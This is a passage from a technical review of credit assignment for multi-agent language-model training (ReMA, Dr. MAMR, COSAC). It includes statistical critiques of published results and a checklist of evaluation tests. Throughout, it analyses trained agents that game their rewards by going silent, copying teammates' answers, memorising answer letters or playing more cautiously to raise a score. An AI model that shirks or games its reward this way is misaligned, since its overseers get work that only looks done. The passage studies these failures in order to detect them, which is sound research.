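In ReMA, the agent that states the final answer went silent, and CCPO has no counterfactual for that agent. One possible counterfactual is the last answer the meta-thinking agent gave before its partner replied. In the ELLIPSE conversation that answer was 2520, so repeating it would earn 0 and correcting it to 1260 would earn +1. This comparison needs no extra rollouts, and it avoids resampling noise because the partner's answer stays fixed. But it only works for turns that follow a complete answer, so a reasoning agent that supplies an intermediate result, such as the corner points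 of a rectangle, would need a different comparison.

### Agents who see earlier answers

Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, estimate counterfactual credit without scoring any additional attempts. Their agents act in a fixed order, and each can see what the earlier ones did. Agent k's credit is

$$A_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1,\dots,a_k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}]$$

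The first term is the expected reward given everything up to and including agent k's action. The second is the expected reward if agent k chooses its action again. In both terms, later agents respond to agent k's choice, so the credit includes its effect on them.

COSAC estimates these averages in three steps. It first collects a batch of ordinary rollouts, each with one reward. A regression then assigns a value to every action of every agent, so that the values in a rollout add up as closely as possible to its reward. Finally, the agents generate alternative continuations, and the regression predicts their rewards. Generating the continuations still takes time, and in one experiment Deshmukh and colleagues allotted three hours to each COSAC run and one and a half hours to each run with a shared reward.

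That experiment used four agents based on the small model Qwen3-0.6B and ten multiple-choice science questions. Each agent saw the reasons and answers of those before it. The team's reward was a mixture,

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{ind}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{cons}}$$

where r_ind is the share of agents that answered correctly. The consensus reward, r_cons, is the share that chose the most common answer if that answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

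| Reward | Average during training, shared | Average during training, COSAC | Final, shared | Final, COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus only (α = 0) | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| Equal mixture (α = 0.5) | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Individual correctness only (α = 1) | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

COSAC had the higher average in every row. Its lead was smallest for individual correctness, where training with the shared reward ended with a slightly higher final reward. The differences in final reward are small compared with the variation between questions.

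Agents can raise both kinds of reward by copying. Suppose the first three agents have all chosen the same answer, which is right with probability p, and the fourth favours a different answer, which is right with probability q. If the fourth agrees with the others, the expected reward is p. If it gives its own answer, the expected reward is 0.75p + 0.25αq. Agreeing is therefore better whenever

$$p > \alpha q$$

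An agent rewarded only for its own correctness (α = 1) should copy the others if they are more likely to be right than it is. If the reward is only for consensus (α = 0), copying is better no matter how confident the agent is that the others are wrong, because its single vote can't change the majority. For p = 0.3 and q = 0.6, the agent should give its own answer at α = 1 and copy at α = 0, and the two choices are equally good at α = 0.5.

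The agents' prompt included an instruction to think independently and not just copy their teammates. But the results are rewards, which are the same whether four agents worked out an answer or three copied the first. COSAC's credit can't distinguish these cases in this experiment either, because its regression's only inputs were the letters the agents chose.

In one published example, four agents answered air, water, water and air when asked which material would spread out to fill a larger container. The shared reward gave each agent an advantage of −0.016. COSAC gave +0.040 and +0.138 to the agents that chose air, the right answer, and −0.109 to the other two. But the first agent had written that only a solid expands to fill space, so it got credit for a right answer with a wrong reason. Each run also trained on one question 25 times, so an agent could earn the reward by memorising the letter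 of the right answer.

In a second experiment, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser wrote short programs together, and only the final program got a score. The average score during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with the shared reward. One task, converting degrees to radians, accounted for 81% of the difference. COSAC scored higher on four of the ten tasks, lower on four and the same on two, and the two methods usually had the same score by the end of training. These figures don't show whether the planner or reviewer did anything useful.

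### Noise and team size

With a shared reward, each agent's update also reflects random variation in the other agents' contributions. If each agent adds an independent and equally variable amount to the team's reward, an agent accounts for half of the reward's variance in a team of two but only a ninth in a team of nine. Counterfactual credit should therefore help more in larger teams.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested this in a simple game in which agents choose among four actions in turn. They gave every method the same number of scored attempts and measured regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward. With two agents, the shared reward had slightly lower regret than COSAC (0.116 against 0.125). With four agents the two were level, and with ten COSAC had lower regret (0.102 against 0.125). C3, which replays the rest of the game after changing an agent's action, did worst at most team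 sizes because its replays took up scored attempts that the other methods used for training.

Ben-Gal and Tong found a similar pattern with language models. In their teams, several agents based on Llama-3.2-3B each answer a school mathematics question. A router then picks one answer, and only that answer is scored. Removal credit subtracts from this score the score the router would be expected to get without the agent. Before training, the noise of this credit for one role was 0.41 times that of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine.

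Less noise didn't improve training with three agents. Over seven runs, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward, 3.4 with removal credit and 3.3 with a version designed to be quieter. With nine agents, removal credit won 24 of 30 comparisons against the shared reward, in a test whose predictions Ben-Gal and Tong had registered in advance. It also tolerated larger updates:

| Learning rate | Gain, shared reward | Gain, removal credit | Collapsed agents, shared reward | Collapsed agents, removal credit |
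|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 points | +4.6 points | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 points | +4.9 points | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 points | +8.3 points | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

An agent counted as collapsed if its accuracy ended more than five points below that of the untrained agent. Removal credit had no clear lead over rewarding the agent whose answer the router picked, winning 21 of those 30 comparisons. The router picked at random in this test, which removes the usual bias of that simpler rule. The nine agents never saw one another's answers, so they had nothing to copy. The experiment shows that individual credit can speed up learning in a large team, but it provides little evidence about laziness.

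Removal credit can also be noisier than the reward it replaces. When the router had learned to prefer some agents, the estimate was 1.9 times as noisy as the shared reward early in training and 15.4 times as noisy later. The formula divides by the probability that the router picks an agent, so a result that had a 1% chance of being observed gets multiplied by 100.

### Rewarding useful information

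If each agent knows something the others don't, one can score messages by what they tell the team. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built such a training task in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. A table rates several options as poor, average or good on several attributes. Each agent sees only some of the ratings, and the team has to find the option with the highest total.

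The software can calculate how likely each option is to be the best, given what an agent has seen and heard. If P_i(y*) is the probability that agent i's information gives to the correct option, the team's surprisal is

$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P_i(y^*)$$

The value of a message is the amount by which it lowers this sum. If a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it lowers each listener's surprisal by one bit, so its value is two bits. Repeating a rating that everyone already knows has no value, and a small penalty per statement makes the net reward slightly negative. A speaker is rewarded for a true statement only if it had evidence for it, and is penalized for inventing ratings. Unlike Dr. MAMR's influence bonus, this reward depends on the correct answer, so an agent gets no reward for persuading others of a mistake.

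Chen and colleagues score two other behaviours separately. A request for a missing rating earns credit according to how much a truthful reply would help, even before anyone replies. Each agent also gives private answers, choosing an option and calculating the totals from the ratings available to it. An agent that copied its partner's totals would lose points wherever the two had different ratings.

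The training improved three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on all seven other collaboration tasks tested, and gave each the highest total score among the methods compared. One of the other methods used the same training task but rewarded only the team's final outcome, so the split information alone doesn't explain the improvement. The trained agents also disclosed more of their private evidence and less often failed to use what teammates told them. The method is hard to use elsewhere mainly because it requires calculating P_i, which is possible for a small table of ratings but not for a step in a mathematical proof.

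### When counterfactual credit misleads

Difference rewards can undervalue interchangeable agents. If two agents each always find the right answer, removing either one changes nothing, so both have a difference reward of 0, even though the team would fail if both were removed. A penalty for long replies would then push each agent to stop contributing, and updating both at once could make both stop. Updating one agent at a time would help, because once one stops, the team needs the other. That isn't possible when the agents share weights, as ReMA's do.

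A regression that adds up separate values for each agent can't represent such overlaps. Deshmukh and colleagues compared COSAC with a shared reward in a two-agent game where only the combination of actions mattered. With separate values, COSAC had a regret of 0.144, worse than the 0.104 for the shared reward. Using values for pairs of actions lowered COSAC's regret to 0.084, but the number of combinations grows quickly with team size.

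An agent's credit also depends on how good its partner currently is. Suppose a checker repairs 37.5% of the solver's mistakes and never spoils a right answer. If the solver is right 60% of the time, the checker adds 15 percentage points. If the solver improves to 90%, the same checker adds fewer than 4. A falling difference reward can therefore mean that the partner has improved, so researchers should compare it with the checker's correction rate before calling the checker lazy.

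Replaying long conversations can take a lot of compute. With 16 rollouts of ten messages each, removing each message once and continuing from there would take up to 160 extra continuations per question. *From Reasoning to Agentic* says that both branches must start from the same state and use the same later agents and scoring, or the difference in their results may come from something other than the removed turn. It recommends running identical branches several times to see how much their results vary by chance.

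### Small and large teams

Few of these experiments measured laziness. Chen and colleagues came closest by checking whether agents disclosed what they knew and used what they heard. Li and colleagues removed the Thinker, but only from teams trained with CCPO. The COSAC results and those of Ben-Gal and Tong concern reward, accuracy and noise. He and colleagues judge groups mainly by their accuracy with equal resources, but they also label model calls as waiting, negotiation or work, which could help identify idle agents.

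For a team of two or three, a shared reward is a reasonable default. In two studies, it matched or slightly outperformed individual credit in the smallest teams, and CCPO's gains were small and uneven. The difference reward is still useful for measuring whether an agent contributes. If removing an agent on test questions doesn't lower accuracy, the team isn't benefiting from it. In that case, giving the agent information its partner lacks is more promising than changing the credit rule, because a difference reward favours the same behaviour on average as the shared reward.

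The case for individual credit is stronger with six or more agents, since the shared reward becomes noisier as the team grows. Removal credit suits teams where the software can score the result with one agent removed, using little computation and adding little noise. If scoring takes a lot of computation, a regression like COSAC's needs no extra scores, but its action categories have to distinguish a copied answer from an independent one, or both get the same credit.

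## Testing whether a repair has worked

If a repair works, the team should solve more problems than one agent trained on the same data. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison at three model sizes. They trained a single model with ordinary GRPO and compared it with ReMA and Dr. MAMR teams on seven sets of mathematics problems, with one attempt per problem. The training questions came from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved:

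| Model size | Single agent (GRPO) | ReMA | Dr. MAMR | Dr. MAMR's lead over the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.70 | 42.62 | 48.07 | +2.37 |
| 7 billion | 55.08 | 51.97 | 58.43 | +3.35 |
| 14 billion | 58.05 | 57.24 | 62.49 | +4.44 |

At every model size, the single agent did better on average than the ReMA team but worse than the Dr. MAMR team. Dr. MAMR led in 19 of the 21 individual comparisons. The two exceptions were MATH500 and the school mathematics set GSM8K, both with the largest model.

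These averages weight every test set equally. AIME24 has 30 problems and GSM8K has 1,319, so one AIME24 problem moves the average as much as 44 GSM8K problems. Without AIME24 and AMC23, which has 40 problems, Dr. MAMR's lead over the single agent shrinks to 0.6, 2.5 and 2.7 points.

A higher team score can also mean that the model has become better at mathematics, not at working with a partner. Giving the trained model the same questions without a partner can separate the two. When He and colleagues did this with groups of four 9-billion-parameter agents, on tasks where each agent knew only some of the facts, one round of training made the group more accurate but didn't improve the agents' accuracy alone. On planning problems, the share of valid plans rose from 61.3% to 95.0% for the group and from 42.3% to 77.3% for one of its agents. Much of the group's gain therefore didn't depend on its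 final choice. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test for Dr. MAMR.

### How large the differences are compared with chance

With 7-billion-parameter models, the single agent scored 16.67% on AIME24 and Dr. MAMR scored 20.00%, or five problems against six. The standard error estimates how much a score would vary with a different sample of similar problems. For a score p on n problems, it is

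$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 20% on 30 problems has a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. For the difference between two independent scores, one adds the squares of their standard errors and takes the square root:

| Test set | Problems | Single agent | Dr. MAMR | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 16.67 | 20.00 | +3.33 | 10.0 |
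| AMC23 | 40 | 55.00 | 62.50 | +7.50 | 11.0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 34.70 | 38.24 | +3.54 | 4.1 |
| Gaokao2023en | 385 | 64.60 | 65.20 | +0.60 | 3.4 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 75.50 | 78.60 | +3.10 | 2.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 512 or 675 | 48.60 | 52.34 | +3.74 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.50 | 92.12 | +1.62 | 1.1 |
| Average | | 55.08 | 58.43 | +3.35 | 2.3 |

Researchers often ask for a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance, and no row reaches that. The average lead is 1.4 standard errors here, 1.0 with the smallest model and 1.9 with the largest. The leads are all in the same direction, which makes chance a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern. The lead also appears to grow with model size, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to better instruction-following, but that growth could easily be due to chance.

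The evidence for a fall in accuracy under ReMA is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues link laziness to a drop on MATH500 from 75.0% to 74.4%, which is three problems in 500, with a standard error of 2.7 points. A paired test would be more precise because both systems answered the same questions. It counts only the problems that one system got right and the other got wrong, and checks whether they favour one system more than chance would. The evidence would be strongest if the systems differed on only three problems, all in favour of the untrained one. But even if the systems were equally accurate, three such problems would all favour the same system a quarter of the time. These two scores therefore can't show that training lowered accuracy, whichever problems each system got right.

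Standard errors of this kind also leave out differences between training runs. He and colleagues compared a second round of training with a control and found a lead of 19.2 points in the first run. Over four more runs, the lead was 11.5 points and always positive, so the first run alone would have exaggerated it. All of Dr. MAMR's scores at a given size apparently come from one run, so the seven test sets are not independent tests of the method.

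Larger sets of previously unused problems make small gains easier to confirm. In their planning experiment, He and colleagues tested each new version of the model against the previous one on 800 such problems. The standard errors were between 1.0 and 2.0 points, small enough to detect a gain of 2.1 points in the last round.

### Where the ReMA scores come from

Dr. MAMR's lead over ReMA at 7 billion parameters is clearer, at 6.5 points or 2.8 standard errors. However, some of the ReMA scores match those that Wan and colleagues had published for a different version of ReMA:

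| Test set | ReMA in Wan and colleagues' single-exchange results | ReMA in Zhang and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.40 | 74.40 |
| GSM8K | 90.60 | 90.60 |
| Gaokao2023en | 57.92 | 57.92 |
| Minerva Math | 34.93 | 34.93 |
| AIME24 | 20.00 | 13.33 |
| AMC23 | 57.50 | 50.00 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.30 | 42.58 |
| Average | 53.09 | 51.97 |

Wan and colleagues trained the single-exchange version on MATH, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe training on DeepScaleR with many exchanges. Two equally good teams with independent results would solve exactly the same number of MATH500 problems only about 3% of the time, so four exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues' paper doesn't explain the matches.

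A team with a single exchange always has a turn count T of 1, so the turn normalisation divides by 1 and changes nothing. If the 74.4% result comes from such a team, it isn't evidence that the normalisation lowered accuracy.

The 75.0% score has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the score of an untrained model prompted to use the meta-thinking and reasoning roles. But all seven scores in that column equal those that Wan and colleagues reported for a single model prompted to reason step by step. In Wan and colleagues' results, that untrained model scored 75.0%, compared with 74.4% for a trained single-exchange team.

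Two other details need checking before anyone reuses these numbers. One pass through 500 problems can only give scores that are multiples of 0.2%, so it can't produce the single agent's 75.50%. On OlympiadBench, the ReMA and Dr. MAMR scores correspond to 218 and 268 correct answers out of 512, but not to a whole number out of the usual 675, so the systems may not all have answered the same problems.

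None of this affects the transcripts, the influence measurements or the training curves. Dr. MAMR would still lead by 5.3 points, instead of 6.5, if one used Wan and colleagues' average for ReMA. But the size of its advantage over a multi-turn ReMA team will remain uncertain until someone trains both systems on the same data and publishes both systems' answers to each problem.

### Why the two papers disagree about single agents

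Wan and colleagues found that ReMA beat single-agent training, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. Most of the disagreement comes from the single agent:

| | Single agent after reinforcement learning | ReMA | ReMA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 50.48 | 53.09 | +2.61 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 55.08 | 51.97 | −3.11 |

The single agent scored 4.6 points higher in the later paper and ReMA scored 1.1 points lower, so the single agent's gain accounts for about 80% of the reversal. The single agent scored about 10 points higher on both Gaokao2023en and OlympiadBench, but slightly lower on MATH500 and GSM8K.

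The training differed in at least the dataset and the algorithm. Wan and colleagues trained on MATH with REINFORCE++, while Zhang and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR with GRPO. Either change could have helped the single agent, and neither group tested them separately.

ReMA's original lead was also fragile. It solved four more AIME24 problems and three more AMC23 problems than the single agent in the table, but averaged half a point less on the five larger sets. In a separate experiment on judging which of two answers was better, the Qwen team scored 70.22% and the single agent 71.15%, while a team based on Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher than its single agent.

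The Llama-3.1-8B results also show how a weak baseline can exaggerate a team's gain. Reinforcement learning lowered the single agent's average on the mathematics sets from 35.89% to 33.32%. The ReMA team reached 36.97%, 3.7 points above the trained single agent but only 1.1 above the untrained model.

Researchers should therefore train the single agent as carefully as the team, including searching for good training settings. They should also give it supervised examples comparable to Dr. MAMR's restart conversations, such as corrected solutions from the same source.

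### Spending the same computation on independent answers

Even a well-trained single agent may be too easy an opponent if the team writes more text. The extra computation could instead pay for several independent answers and a majority vote. He and colleagues compare groups with this alternative by converting a group's output into a number of independent agents:

$$n_B = \frac{\text{tokens the group writes per question}}{\text{tokens one independent agent writes per question}}$$

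They then check whether the group beats one agent, a majority vote of n_B agents, and finally pass@n_B, the chance that at least one of the n_B agents is right. If p_x is the chance that one agent solves question x, pass@n is

$$T(n) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-p_x)^n\big]$$

No method of choosing among the n answers can beat pass@n, because it can't choose a correct answer that isn't among them. A group that beats pass@n must have produced some correct answers through its conversation.

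Suppose a team writes 3,000 tokens per question and a single agent writes 1,000, so n_B is 3. If the single agent has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, a majority vote of three independent agents is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%, and pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%. A team that scores 63% does better than the single agent but scores below the majority vote. Real gains from voting are often smaller, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

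He and colleagues tested three existing methods (debate, a shared message board and a coordinator that delegates subtasks) with 9-billion-parameter agents that all saw the whole question. On six test sets, none beat the vote. On a further test of graduate-level science questions, four 27-billion-parameter agents reached 90.9% with a message board and 89.9% with debate, but neither result was clearly better than even a single agent's.

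The results changed when the agents had different information. On HiddenBench, each of the four agents knows some facts that the others don't, and the facts they all know point to a wrong option. Groups that passed on their private facts word for word reached 95.9%, 31 points above pass@n_B, and used about as many tokens as six independent agents. A two-round debate used more tokens and reached 68.8%, which beat the vote but not pass@n_B.

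ReMA's agents work on the same question without private facts, so the vote is the relevant comparison. He and colleagues didn't train the groups in these comparisons to cooperate, so Dr. MAMR might do better. Zhang and colleagues gave the Dr. MAMR and ReMA teams up to K attempts per problem, and Dr. MAMR's lead grew with K on the hardest test sets. But this test compared two teams rather than a team and a vote, and teams can use different numbers of tokens for the same number of attempts. The missing comparison is between Dr. MAMR and a vote among copies of the GRPO-trained agent, with both using the same number of tokens.

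This test is also useful because a repair for laziness usually makes conversations longer. A team with a silent agent uses little more compute than a single agent, so n_B is close to 1. When the silent agent starts working, n_B rises and the vote becomes harder to beat. He and colleagues count only the tokens that agents write, not those they read, which favours teams that repeatedly read a long conversation. Anyone who also pays for the tokens agents read should include them in the count.

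### Choosing a measure that training did not reward

A team could pass all these tests while one agent remains lazy, so the agent's behaviour needs a separate test. That test should use a measure that was not used in training. Causal influence is therefore unsuitable for testing Dr. MAMR, which uses it in training.

A rewarded score can improve while agents do less, as He and colleagues found when they trained agents to play the cooperative card game Hanabi. A Hanabi team scores one point for each card it plays correctly but gets zero if it makes too many mistakes. The untrained team always got zero. After one round of training, its average score was 0.68, although it played fewer cards per game (1.21 instead of 1.36). The agents had become more cautious because the filter that selected the training examples had removed every uncertain play. Judged by the score alone, they would have seemed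 to be better players.

Two suitable tests for a ReMA team are planting an error in a message that the reasoning agent reads and giving that agent a different partner.

### Planting an error in the partner's message

Suppose the meta-thinking agent has correctly solved the ELLIPSE problem, with an answer of 1260. A tester can edit its message to overlook the second E and give 2520 instead, then let the reasoning agent reply. A useful agent corrects or at least questions the count, while a lazy one sends a blank reply or repeats 2520.

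The test should use problems that the reasoning agent can solve alone, because otherwise a missed error may reflect a lack of ability. The agent should also see some of its partner's unedited messages, so the tester can count how many right answers it spoils. If the partner is right 80% of the time, an agent that corrects 60% of wrong solutions and spoils 5% of right ones raises the team's accuracy by 8 percentage points. Running the same test on the untrained model shows whether training improved or damaged the agent's ability to correct its partner. With 100 errors per model, a fall in the correction rate from 60% to 40% would be almost three standard errors.

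Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, for instance if the edited line clashes with the text around it, so it helps to include real errors from the team's failed conversations. Dr. MAMR's restart training included planted errors, so a test with similar ones would partly measure what its agents had practised. Planting a new kind of error in the meta-thinking agent's messages would be more informative.

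Published work comes close to this test but doesn't apply it to lazy agents. Huang and colleagues (2024) studied teams with faulty members, and Zhang and colleagues cite them as finding that teams with a boss and workers coped better than flat or linear ones. Every HiddenBench task has a misleading start, because the shared facts favour the wrong option. In one conversation that He and colleagues print, an argument misled even an agent that had all the facts. An active agent can therefore fail the test too, so the results should include transcripts to show whether an agent argued wrongly or wrote nothing.

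### Swapping the partner

A lazy reasoning agent may look harmless beside a partner that solves everything. Its weakness should appear when the new partner only plans and leaves the calculation to it. Agents that share weights can still take part in this test, because the tester can load the trained model for one role and the untrained model for the other. That gives four combinations, shown here with invented accuracies:

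| | Untrained reasoning agent | Trained reasoning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained meta-thinking agent | 50% | 41% |
| Trained meta-thinking agent | 57% | 57% |

In the bottom row, it makes no difference which reasoning agent the team uses, so the trained meta-thinking agent doesn't depend on its partner's skill. In the top row, where the partner needs help, the trained reasoning agent does worse than the untrained one. Together, these results would suggest that training had made the reasoning agent lazy. If it had scored 56% in the top row instead of 41%, it would still be capable, and its trained partner would just have little need for its help.

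A low score with one new partner isn't conclusive, because agents trained together may develop habits that the new partner doesn't share, such as a particular way of asking for the next step. Testing with several partners, including a different model prompted only to plan, makes it easier to rule out mismatched habits as the cause.

Some earlier experiments used parts of this idea. Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from their trained teams, and Malenfant paired language models with scripted partners that always helped. Neither compared a reasoning agent before and after a repair for laziness. For Dr. MAMR, the most informative version of this test would pair each of the two reasoning agents, its own and ReMA's, with the same set of planners and count how many problems each pair solves.

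### Checklist

- Train a single agent on the same data, with comparable supervised examples and equal effort spent on its settings.
- Rerun every baseline on the same problems, and keep the answer to each problem so that a paired test is possible.
- Report the number of problems behind each percentage, and repeat the training at least a few times.
- Compare the team with a majority vote of single agents that uses the same number of tokens.
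- Run the trained model without a partner to see how much of the gain remains.
- Plant errors in the partner's messages, and count both the errors the agent corrects and the right answers it spoils.
- Pair the agent with partners it has not trained with, including one that only plans.
- Keep at least one measure of each agent's contribution out of the training reward.
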